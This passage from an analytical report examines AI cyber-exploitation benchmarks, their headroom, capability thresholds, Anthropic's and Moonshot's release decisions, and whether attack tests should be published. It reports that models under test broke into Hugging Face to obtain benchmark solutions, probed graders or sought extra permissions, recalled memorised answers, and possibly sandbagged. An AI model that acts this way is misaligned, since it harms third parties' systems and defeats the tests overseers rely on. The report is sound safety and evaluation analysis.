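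ExploitGym appears to have the most room left. Its best score has risen from 17.5% in May to GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5%, which leaves 51.5 points. The rise is hard to measure exactly because the test conditions also changed. OpenAI tested Astra on a revised version that has 869 tasks and cuts off internet access throughout each run. It also limited tokens instead of time, but says dropping the time limit made little difference because its models are fast.

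Anthropic's models show similar progress, and their results show why it is useful to test whether models can exploit flaws as well as find them. The system card for Claude Opus 5 says the model became better at identifying flaws but remained far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 was well ahead of Opus 5 on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

### What the remaining failures could mean

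As with FrontierCyber, nobody knows how many of ExploitGym's tasks can be solved, because exploits are so hard to write that Wang and colleagues don't have a working one for every flaw. One advantage is that a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has written.

At least 48.5% of ExploitGym is solvable on the best available estimate, so the real headroom could be anything up to 51.5 points. In May, all the models together had solved 239 tasks, or 27%, including the six-hour runs. Astra alone has now solved about 368 of the 869 tasks in the revised version, so the earlier total was well below the limit. OpenAI also reports that Astra solved some tasks from a set chosen for being extremely difficult or impossible.

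The limit of one attempt per task matters less for ranking models than for judging risk. With 898 tasks, luck moves a score like Mythos Preview's 17.5% by only about 1.3 points. But attackers aren't limited to one attempt or one model, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview together solved 186 tasks in two hours, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview alone.

Academic researchers designed ExploitGym, but its authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic itself ran the tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Cheng and colleagues say that all models had identical prompts, while Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. Neither says how much the file helped. For ExploitBench, Anthropic ran the Claude models and then gave the results and full records to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. This is a good arrangement when outsiders can't get access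 to a model. OpenAI's figures for Astra and GPT-6 Cyber come from its own tests.

ExploitBench and ExploitGym both start from a flaw that someone else has found. They don't cover Windows or phones, and they provide little evidence about whether an exploit would work on a machine set up differently from the test machine. Attacking fully updated software would require a flaw that its makers don't know about. Astra found such flaws during Irregular's tests, and it found and used two while attempting the newer version of ExploitBench. In Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test in which all but one of the flaws were previously unknown, Astra broke into 10 of the 22 targets, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

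## What do developers learn from a test that is not saturated?

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the model can't do as well as what it can. Only a test that the model partly fails can help show what it can't do. GPT-6 Astra failed to break into 12 of the 22 Sandbox Bench targets, which gave OpenAI some evidence of the model's limits. If Astra had broken into all 22, OpenAI would have learned only that its limits were somewhere beyond those targets.

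### What a low score can rule out

NIST, the US standards agency, and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20. If K3 could fully exploit 7% of flaws like these, it would have had only about a 5% chance of failing on all 41, so its true rate under the test's conditions is probably below 7%.

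This reasoning works only if nothing else explains the failures. A model may refuse to try, but NIST found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. The tasks may be impossible, but the leading models solved about half of them. The model may also have had too little time or a poor harness, or have underperformed on purpose.

Impossible tasks are a bigger concern on ExploitGym. Its designers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70% of its flaws can be fully exploited with standard defences switched off. If that also holds for the revised version, GPT-6 Cyber's score of 48.5% could rise by only about 12 to 22 points, rather than 51.5.

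Partial credit makes a failure more informative. K3's 32% shows that it made progress on many flaws but stopped before the last steps. A pass-or-fail test would have given it a zero. Lee and Brumley built their 16 steps because earlier tests did not reveal "where models stop when they do not succeed".

A low average score is weak evidence that a model is safe when one success is enough to do harm. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models averaged 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack at least once, according to TechInformed.

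### Capability thresholds

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that define capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protections. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace.

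Anthropic used to rely on "rule-out" tests for this threshold. These were research tasks that a model would probably have to master before it could speed up research much, so failing them was evidence that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives results for several such tasks, including three with a pass mark that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of human work.

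| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | 40-hour mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a piece of low-level code | 190 times (427 with an experimental harness) | 399 times | 300 times |
| Forecast a time series (lower error is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | Below 5.3 |
| Write a compiler (complex tests passed) | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% |

Mythos Preview passed two of these marks and all the lower ones. Anthropic concluded that the suite "no longer provides evidence that capabilities are short of the thresholds of interest". The compiler task still left some room for higher scores, but Anthropic did not use any of these results to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

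The first row also shows how a low score can mislead. Opus 4.6 fell well short of the 40-hour mark with the standard harness, but with an experimental harness it passed the mark easily and also beat Mythos Preview's result.

Anthropic also tracked progress with its own version of Epoch AI's joined index. Most of its tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's position on it was uncertain. According to the card, the "supply of benchmarks at the frontier is still a bottleneck". On this index, Anthropic's progress appeared to have sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the analysts placed the change.

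Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. Staff involved in the work attributed the gains to human research done without much help from AI, and in daily use the model did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. But Anthropic held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model", and it could not publish details of the research behind the gains. The judgement may well be right, but outsiders have to take more of it on trust than if the model had failed the tests.

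The lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic found it "hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". Mythos Preview scored 57% on a set of virology questions with images, where experts had averaged 22%, so that test could not rule out the ability. A harder trial was not saturated. Biologists using the model wrote laboratory protocols with an average of 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, while Anthropic would have considered fewer than 1.8 notable. Anthropic applied strong protections without settling whether the model passed the lower threshold.

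The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. More than a dozen experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic would have treated a rating of 4 from at least a third of them as a meaningful warning, but none of them gave a 4. This supported its conclusion that the model was below the threshold, though expert ratings are a looser measure than a test with fixed answers.

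### The decision on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. They found that it could, with little human guidance, discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write exploits for them. Existing benchmarks could not show how large an advance this was, because the model was, in Anthropic's words, "saturating nearly all of our existing internal and known external capability evaluations". On CyberGym, its 16-point lead over Opus 4.6 looked like an ordinary improvement.

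No public exploit benchmark was hard enough, so Anthropic built a test from already fixed flaws in the Firefox browser. It sorted crashes into 50 groups and had the model make five attempts from each, for a total of 250. The test ran only part of the browser, without some of its normal defences. *Overview*, a summary of the system card, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 84% of attempts, including 72.4% with full code execution, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 15.2%.

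This test had less variety than one might expect from 250 attempts, because almost every successful run used the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes the model started from. When Anthropic removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It used four different flaws across both versions of the test, while Opus 4.6 used only one, and unreliably.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on qualitative evidence. It had Mythos Preview search real software for unknown flaws and then write exploits for them. A working exploit for such a flaw is convincing evidence that a model can write one, but a collection of these cases does not give a success rate that outsiders can compare with another model's. Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Mythos* skipped the card's cyber chapter because its evaluations "can be approximated with 'yes.'"

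On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. It offered access through Project Glasswing, for defensive work only, to organisations that maintain important software. The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. Anthropic's risk assessment under the policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and the card deals with hacking in a separate chapter. So the decision came from Anthropic's judgement about what the model could do, and no benchmark score triggered it.

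About six weeks later, Cheng and colleagues reported results from the three new exploit benchmarks. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved about ten times as many tasks as Opus 4.6. This result supports Anthropic's view that the advance was unusually large, which the CyberGym scores could not have supported.

The new scores don't show whether restricting the model was right, because nobody had specified an ExploitGym score above which a release would be unsafe. The danger also depends on safeguards, such as OpenAI's default filters, as well as on ability. But harder benchmarks would have let Anthropic quantify its concern in April and let other developers compare their own models with Anthropic's. Anthropic has since made these benchmarks a regular part of its testing. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it reported results on both exploit benchmarks, on the Firefox test and on an internal test based on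 flaws from OSS-Fuzz.

The case also shows that a limit may hold only briefly. Anthropic cited an early version's failure to finish an industrial cyber range as a limit on the improvement. The description fits AISI's Cooling Tower, which a newer version of the model had finished by May. The earlier failure was evidence only about one version with one token budget.

### Why GPT-5.5 looked equal to Mythos Preview

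Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated. They said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI found two reasons for the apparent tie. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Others had compared the stronger April version with GPT-5.5 on tests that both models had nearly saturated.

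On Epoch AI's combined index of cyber tests, which includes the new exploit benchmarks, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The 90% confidence intervals are wide and overlap slightly, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. The individual benchmarks are stronger evidence of the gap between the two models, especially ExploitBench, where only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the sandbox.

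The index mostly measures skill at writing exploits. In June 2026 there was no unsaturated public test of finding flaws in source code, and Epoch AI could not say how much better Mythos Preview was at finding them. It looked instead at the number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations, which was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised Glasswing partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if as much had been spent on running them.

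Other evidence suggested a smaller advance. In curl, heavily checked software that AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. But recognising a flaw in selected code is easier than finding it in a whole program, so AISLE's result doesn't show that the small models could have replaced Mythos Preview.

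Comparing two models on the same unsolved problems partly avoids confusing ability with spending. Irregular later made this comparison for OpenAI's models with FrontierCyber, on which GPT-6 Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. On two sets of Irregular's short tasks, which were close to saturation, Astra scored 100% on both, while Sol scored 94% and 85%. A developer with only the short tasks would have seen a modest improvement.

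### Testing a safety measure on Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can also use a benchmark to check whether a safety measure has weakened a dangerous skill. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out attacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Moonshot made the change before publishing the weights because nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

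Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. The test was its own in-house benchmark of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Score on Moonshot's exploit test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
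| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

A test this close to its ceiling can still show that a skill has declined, because scores have plenty of room to fall. The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Whether luck could explain this depends on the number of tasks. The gap would be 2.7 standard errors on a test of 200 independent tasks but only 1.4 on a test of 50. If faulty tasks kept any model from scoring much above 90%, the version without the cuts may have been stronger than its score suggests, and the cuts may have reduced its skill by more than the 9.5-point drop indicates.

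The score can't show that the released model is harmless, because the model solved four-fifths of the tasks and scored far above Kimi K3. The cuts removed only about a sixth of the 57-point gain Moonshot would otherwise have made.

Moonshot's stated aim was the more modest one of not pushing the limits of what freely available models could do, and on its own test the released model scored below DeepSeek's open model. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that the model matched Anthropic's June model on three new cyber ranges. AISI described it as the first open-weight model to reach that level. So by AISI's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro did push the limits of open models, despite the cuts.

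The cuts may have had an effect despite AISI's result, since the version without them might have done better still. Moonshot would have to run both versions on the ranges to find out. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures before it published the weights. Outsiders can now test the released model, but they would need the other version to confirm the size of the reduction. Neither score measures how easily someone could train the missing skill back into the model.

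Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 finished the hardest of AISI's ranges, so the ranges still have headroom. AISI can therefore identify a limit that both models share, as well as their similar level of skill.

### Benchmarks as training targets

Developers can also use a hard benchmark's automatic grader for reinforcement learning, which can help create the ability the benchmark measures. Training on an attack benchmark could make a model better at attacks and make its score a less reliable guide to its performance on other tasks. Developers could use SCONE-bench for such training because Cheng and colleagues released its data and harness publicly, and a program can calculate the score.

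Direct evidence that a developer has trained a model on a named attack benchmark is hard to find, but this is weak reassurance because developers reveal little about their training data. For example, Anthropic describes the data for Mythos Preview as a "proprietary mix" that includes public and private datasets.

There is better evidence that training on tasks with checkable results can raise attack skills quickly. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more of this later kind of training, including reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains". The company also built a shared platform to check the quality of its training environments. Without the cuts, the extra training raised the score on Moonshot's exploit test from 33.3% to 90.5%. Constantin's report does not say whether any of the environments came from public benchmarks.

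The same figures support a reply to the objection. The released model gained almost 48 points even though Moonshot had removed attack-related material, so most of the improvement seems to have come from general training, unless the removal was incomplete. If programming practice alone can turn a weak attacker into a strong one, withholding an attack benchmark will not prevent the skill from developing. AISI had already suggested that attack skills increasingly develop as a by-product of general progress. But the attack material made a difference of 9.5 points near the top of the scale, where further gains are hard to measure. Training directly on attack tasks probably helps, and a public benchmark makes those tasks easier to obtain.

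A public benchmark would save the largest companies some work, but it would save a smaller developer with few security experts much more. The largest companies can build their own environments. For example, OpenAI has 15 internal cyber ranges, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic has its own Firefox and OSS-Fuzz tests.

Testers can also use fresh tasks, as OpenAI did with its newer set of ExploitBench flaws. Fresh tasks won't reveal whether a developer deliberately trained the model on similar ones, but a tester assessing how dangerous the model is may not need to know that, since an attacker can use the skill however the model acquired it.

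Training a model on the skill being tested can even make a low score more informative. A model that has never been trained to write exploits may fail only because nobody has drawn out an ability it could easily develop. If it has been trained extensively and still fails new, solvable tasks, the developer has much stronger evidence that it has reached a limit.

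## Should tests of attack skills be public, and in what form?

Anyone who builds a test of attack skills has to decide how much of it to publish: the tasks, the solutions, the grading software, the records of models' attempts, or only the scores. Scores are of little use to an attacker, but the record of a successful attempt may contain a working exploit.

### Why researchers publish their tests

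Zhang and colleagues released Cybench's code in 2024, with full details of their test runs. They did so because their testing had not revealed significant risks and because they believed that publishing the code would "do more to benefit security than cause harm". The first reason no longer holds, because it depended on models that could solve at most 7 of the 40 tasks. The second is probably stronger now, because they expected a public framework to help researchers track progress and assess new models, which matters more when models are capable of real attacks.

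Cybench's tasks are puzzles written for competitions, so solving one doesn't endanger anyone's software. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues argued for public tests based on real flaws. They say that misjudging a model has more serious consequences as models become more capable. They want security experts to build realistic public benchmarks that cover more kinds of flaws and more stages of an attack. Anthropic released SCONE-bench's dataset and harness alongside its post.

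At the time, Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release, so it evidently considered the model much more dangerous than the test. That is reasonable, since a benchmark can't attack anything by itself. Anthropic also stood to gain from publicity for these tests, because its model led on all three new exploit benchmarks.

Publication lets outsiders find a test's faults. Epoch AI could read CyberGym's task descriptions, so it was able to judge that about 5% of them were too vague. Few outsiders could read FrontierMath's private problems, and about 18 months passed before Epoch AI flagged fatal errors in a third of them in its own review.

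Public tests also make it easier to compare developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US and UK governments have all used ExploitBench, on both American and Chinese models. Their test conditions differed, but readers can at least see how they differed. Moonshot's exploit scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro come from an in-house test, so readers can't compare them with other developers' scores.

However, outsiders can't check a model's results on a public test if they can't use the model. Anthropic itself ran Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anyone could download the tasks, but only Anthropic and its partners could have repeated the runs.

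Defenders can use the same tests to decide what to repair first. Lee and Brumley give the example of two reported flaws. If a model can use one only to crash the software, but can use the other to escape the sandbox with the same effort, the security team should repair the second one first. In a test that only records crashes, the two would look equally urgent.

ExploitGym lets testers switch standard defences on and off, so it can also help defenders find where those defences are weakest. In Wang and colleagues' results, added up across seven models, the defences stopped 85% of otherwise successful exploits in ordinary programs, 77% in the V8 browser engine and 67% in the Linux kernel. The kernel figure covers only 36 exploits, so it is weak evidence that the kernel's defences are the worst of the three. A larger test of this kind could settle the question.

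### Do published flaws help attackers?

An attack benchmark gives anyone who downloads it real flaws and an environment in which to practise exploiting them. But Wang and colleagues argue that the ExploitGym dataset poses no immediate risk, because all of its data comes from public sources and developers had fixed every flaw before the researchers included it.

This is a good answer, but a fix protects only the machines that have it installed. A known flaw can also still be valuable. Google's reward for V8 exploits, for example, covers flaws that are already public, as long as the exploit works on the version in use at the time.

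ExploitGym also contains some previously unpublished material. For some flaws, no triggering input was available, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write one and then checked it by hand. Such an input is far from a working exploit, but it saves an attacker the first step.

Older software flaws are safer to publish than recent ones, but they test a model's skill less reliably. Most users have probably installed the fix for a flaw from 2024, but a model's training data may include a description of it. A benchmark's owners could keep recent flaws private until most users have installed the fixes, then publish the flaws and replace them with newer ones.

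The tasks alone leave an attacker with a lot to do. Lee and Brumley point out that their test stops at a working exploit on one fixed version of V8. It doesn't cover turning that exploit into an attack that works on unfamiliar machines and avoids security software.

Records of models' attempts could be more useful to an attacker. Wang and colleagues warn that skilled attackers might be able to turn a model's partial attempt into a working exploit. Lee and Brumley still published the transcripts of every publicly available model they tested, including some that had gained partial control of the browser engine. Their release leaves out Mythos Preview, the non-public model that wrote all the complete exploits in the main runs.

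Publishing the transcripts lets outsiders check them for cheating, but vetted researchers could do the same under an agreement. The case for full publication seems weaker for transcripts of successful attacks than for anything else a benchmark's owners might release.

Neither team reports a real attack that used its benchmark, but this is only mildly reassuring because an attacker would have no reason to tell them. The extra harm from publishing old, repaired flaws is plausible but unproven, and it is probably small for flaws that attackers could already look up in the same databases.

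### A training ground for attack models

Lee and Brumley discuss using their automatic grader to train models. They argue that reinforcement learning works better with a grader that always gives the same result for the same submission than with a judge model whose verdict may vary. They also see an advantage in using the same environment for training and testing.

Some of the features that make ExploitBench a good measure of attack skills also make it useful for training them. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a model that never completes an exploit scores zero on every attempt, so training has no success to reinforce. ExploitBench scores 16 steps, so a model can earn a reward much earlier. Claude Opus 4.7 completed no exploits, but it gained some control inside the sandbox on 12 flaws, and a developer could reward that progress.

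Training a model on the benchmark would also ruin it as a test of that model. Lee and Brumley did not reserve separate flaws for training, so a developer that trained on all 41 would have no unseen ones left for testing.

There is no direct evidence that anyone has trained a model this way. A group without the experts to build its own tasks would have the most to gain. ExploitGym's 898 flaws would be more useful to such a group than ExploitBench's 41, although the group would also have to run a judge model to tell which exploits used the intended flaw.

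Withholding a benchmark would probably delay such a group only briefly. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. AISI's December results for the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro fit that forecast.

### Contamination and leaked answers

The evidence that publication harms measurement is much stronger. Models have recited official solutions to SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-6 Astra exploited a flaw it remembered instead of the one ExploitBench had given it. Irregular warns that success on a publicly documented flaw can mix reasoning and recall, which makes it poor evidence that a model could have found the flaw itself.

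Test designers can publish a benchmark without publishing usable answers. ExploitBench uses fresh random values so that copied answers don't work, but a model can still remember a method. Lee and Brumley saw models apply general techniques from their training data, much as a human expert would, but they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every run.

ExploitGym has some protection because nobody has written a full exploit for many of the flaws it includes. The protection is weaker for the kernel flaws that came from a Google competition, whose entries included working exploits and detailed explanations. Wang and colleagues removed the exploit details from the task descriptions, but the originals came from a public source. The researchers rely on ExploitGym's judge to reject attempts that only reproduce a known exploit.

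Some parts of a test work only if they stay secret. In one of Irregular's phone challenges, the company installs an app with a distinctive name that the phone's browser has no legitimate way to discover. If a model working through the browser mentions the name, it has probably got past one of the phone's protections, even if it never reaches the final goal. If Irregular published the name, a later model might mention it only because it was in the training data.

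### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym when the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models were trying to obtain solutions to the benchmark. OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse and left out the filters it uses in public products to measure their full ability. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

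The incident is poor evidence against publishing ExploitGym. The company running the test had built the models itself, and a private test with the same safeguards could have ended the same way. But withholding solutions protects a test only if the model can't reach them. Generating new secrets for each run is safer, because there is nothing useful to steal beforehand.

It also shows how hard such a test is to contain. A tester measuring how well a model can break into systems doesn't yet know how strong the barriers around the test need to be. They should therefore be strong enough to contain a model much better than the tester expects. This is especially important when the tester has switched off the model's safeguards, which would otherwise add a second layer of protection.

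Models had already shown milder signs of looking for ways around a test. Lee and Brumley audited ExploitBench's main runs and found 19 cases in which a model tried to inspect the grading system or gain extra permissions, and two in which it tried to write files outside its workspace. The test environment blocked every attempt.

After the break-in, OpenAI tightened the controls on its infrastructure and accepted that this would slow its research. It said it was also strengthening containment, monitoring and access controls for models in development. It deactivated and encrypted the prototype, which it had never intended to release. When it later tested GPT-6 Astra, it used a version of ExploitGym that blocks internet access throughout each run.

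Publishing a benchmark lets more organisations run it, and some will have weaker security than OpenAI. Along with the tasks, the benchmark's owners could publish containment requirements, including complete isolation from the internet and a person who can stop the run. They couldn't force anyone to comply, but journals and leaderboards could refuse results from testers who didn't.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's announcement, argues that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had already pointed to this level of ability. OpenAI likewise cited AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports the argument that testing keeps the public informed, but AISI did so by publishing scores from tests it kept private. Informing the public may therefore require much less disclosure than letting outsiders check a test.

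It was also hard to predict from the scores that models would use their skills to cheat, because a test of whether a model can break into a system doesn't measure when it will try to do so without permission.

### What each form of release protects

| Form of release | Examples | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | Cybench, SCONE-bench, and ExploitBench except for some transcripts | Outsiders' ability to repeat and check the test | Control over who trains on the tasks |
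| Tasks open, solutions withheld or unwritten | ExploitGym | The answers | Proof that every task is solvable |
| Public sample, private test set | Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, with about a fifth of its prompts public | Most of the tasks | Outside checks of the private part |
| Private test, published scores | FrontierCyber, AISI's cyber ranges | Tasks, solutions and newly found flaws | Outside checks of the tasks, and use by other testers |
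| Classified test | The US government's process | Everything, including what the test covers | Public scores and most outside scrutiny |

Publishing a random sample of a benchmark's tasks can help reveal contamination. Suppose a benchmark has 200 public tasks and 800 private ones, and a model solves 60% of the public tasks but only 40% of the private ones. Random selection makes the two groups about equally hard. The gap is about five standard errors, which is very unlikely to be luck, so the model has probably trained on the public tasks.

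A good compromise for an attack benchmark would be to publish a random sample of the older flaws and keep the rest private, along with all the recent ones, which are the riskiest to publish. The owners could then compare scores on the public and private older flaws. If they published only the oldest flaws, a gap between public and private scores might just mean that newer flaws are harder to exploit.

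An index can also combine public and private tests. Artificial Analysis uses private or held-out material for 60% of its Intelligence Index, so memorising every public answer could directly inflate only the other 40%. Readers still have to trust whoever holds the private material, and for FrontierMath that includes OpenAI.

Secrecy can prevent memorisation, but it can't stop models from becoming more capable, so private tests such as AISI's Zero Energy range saturate too.

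Secrecy also hides mistakes. Outsiders know about the setup error in Zero Energy only because AISI disclosed it. A less candid organisation could have published the same scores without mentioning the error.

There is an unusual reason to keep FrontierCyber private. Irregular plants no flaws in its challenges, so publishing them would do little direct harm, but successful attempts may reveal flaws that the manufacturers don't know about. Irregular's introductory post described the design and some example challenges but gave no scores for named models. Irregular later published totals for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

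Publishing FrontierCyber's challenges would also help fewer testers than publishing ExploitBench did, because Irregular runs some of them on racks of physical phones and routers that it has to reset to the same state before each attempt. For this kind of test, publishing detailed methods and scores would give outsiders most of the benefit, especially if Irregular also let a few independent experts inspect the private material.

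Tests of old software can also reveal previously unknown flaws. Wang and colleagues say that if ExploitGym reveals one, they will withhold the related material until a fix is available or 90 days have passed. This deadline is standard in security research, but the material could become public before a fix exists.

For old flaws that most users have patched, the case for publishing the tasks is stronger than the case against, because the benefits to measurement are well documented and the harm is mostly hypothetical. The case for publishing is weaker for recent flaws, complete exploits and transcripts of successful attacks, because these are more useful to attackers and outsiders can check them under an agreement instead.

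### The classified process in the United States

The US government has chosen the most secretive option. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which gave several departments and agencies until 1 August to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

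The order also called for a voluntary framework in which developers can ask whether a model meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before offering the model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licensing system.

The White House had completed the AI framework by 3 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The benchmarking process and the threshold are classified. The White House also withheld the framework itself, although it is unclassified. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the details, so outside researchers and US allies had to guess how the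 process would work.

By late August the NSA had taken a key role in the testing. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic facts that remained unknown, including which models the framework covers. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, although the order states otherwise.

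The government finished the framework about when the order required, but the public can't tell whether the benchmark was ready, what it measures, or whether any model has reached the threshold.

Secrecy does have advantages. A classified test can use flaws and methods that a government would not want to publish, and its tasks are unlikely to end up in a model's training data. It may also be more realistic than a public test, because its designers can draw on what they know about real attacks.

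The main disadvantage of a classified test is that few people can check it for mistakes. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with "no outside validation". Skilled teams built FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro, but later reviews found serious faults in about a third of the tasks. There is no reason to assume a classified test would be free of such faults.

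Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and work with the relevant agencies, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision. Independent assessment would take more time and money, but it would add a check without making the test public.

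But it would not give the public any scores. A short unclassified summary could provide them without revealing the tasks. The order already allows the government to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Governments can publish useful results, as NIST and AISI did for Kimi K3.

A government can also keep its test data private without classifying the whole process. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a platform, announced in July, that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. This resembles an ordinary private test set owned by a public agency.

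The framework has another gap. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it excludes open models and covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. The government can still download and test an open-weight model after release, but testing before release matters most for these models because nobody can recall them once they are released.

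### Trusted access to models

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer trusted access to vetted security researchers. This controls who can use a capable model without its usual filters, rather than who can see a test. Cheng and colleagues say that Anthropic's programme lets the company block suspicious activity more aggressively without cutting off legitimate defenders.

For closed models, this control probably limits misuse more than withholding a benchmark would, because public tasks are much less useful to someone whose model is blocked from working on them. In Wang and colleagues' test, OpenAI's default filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5, although the test used only plain requests.

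Trusted access also makes public benchmarks more useful to honest researchers. Without it, ExploitGym, which was built by academics, would have measured OpenAI's filters instead of GPT-5.5's abilities. But the developer decides who gets access and could turn away researchers whose findings might embarrass it. Published criteria would make such decisions easier to challenge. Liu recommends that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" in the government's framework, which currently has no public ones.

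These programmes can't control open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the developer's filters. The programmes can also fail defenders who have not joined in time. While responding to the July break-in, Hugging Face first tried a model from a leading US developer, but the model's safeguards hindered its work, according to Fortune (2026). The company then turned to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

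*OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) quotes a statement by Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who concluded that defenders everywhere need broad access to AI. Delangue has a commercial interest in openness, but his company's experience supports the point about defenders, because OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the attack. Organisations that host widely used software and data would be better protected if AI developers vetted them for access before an emergency.
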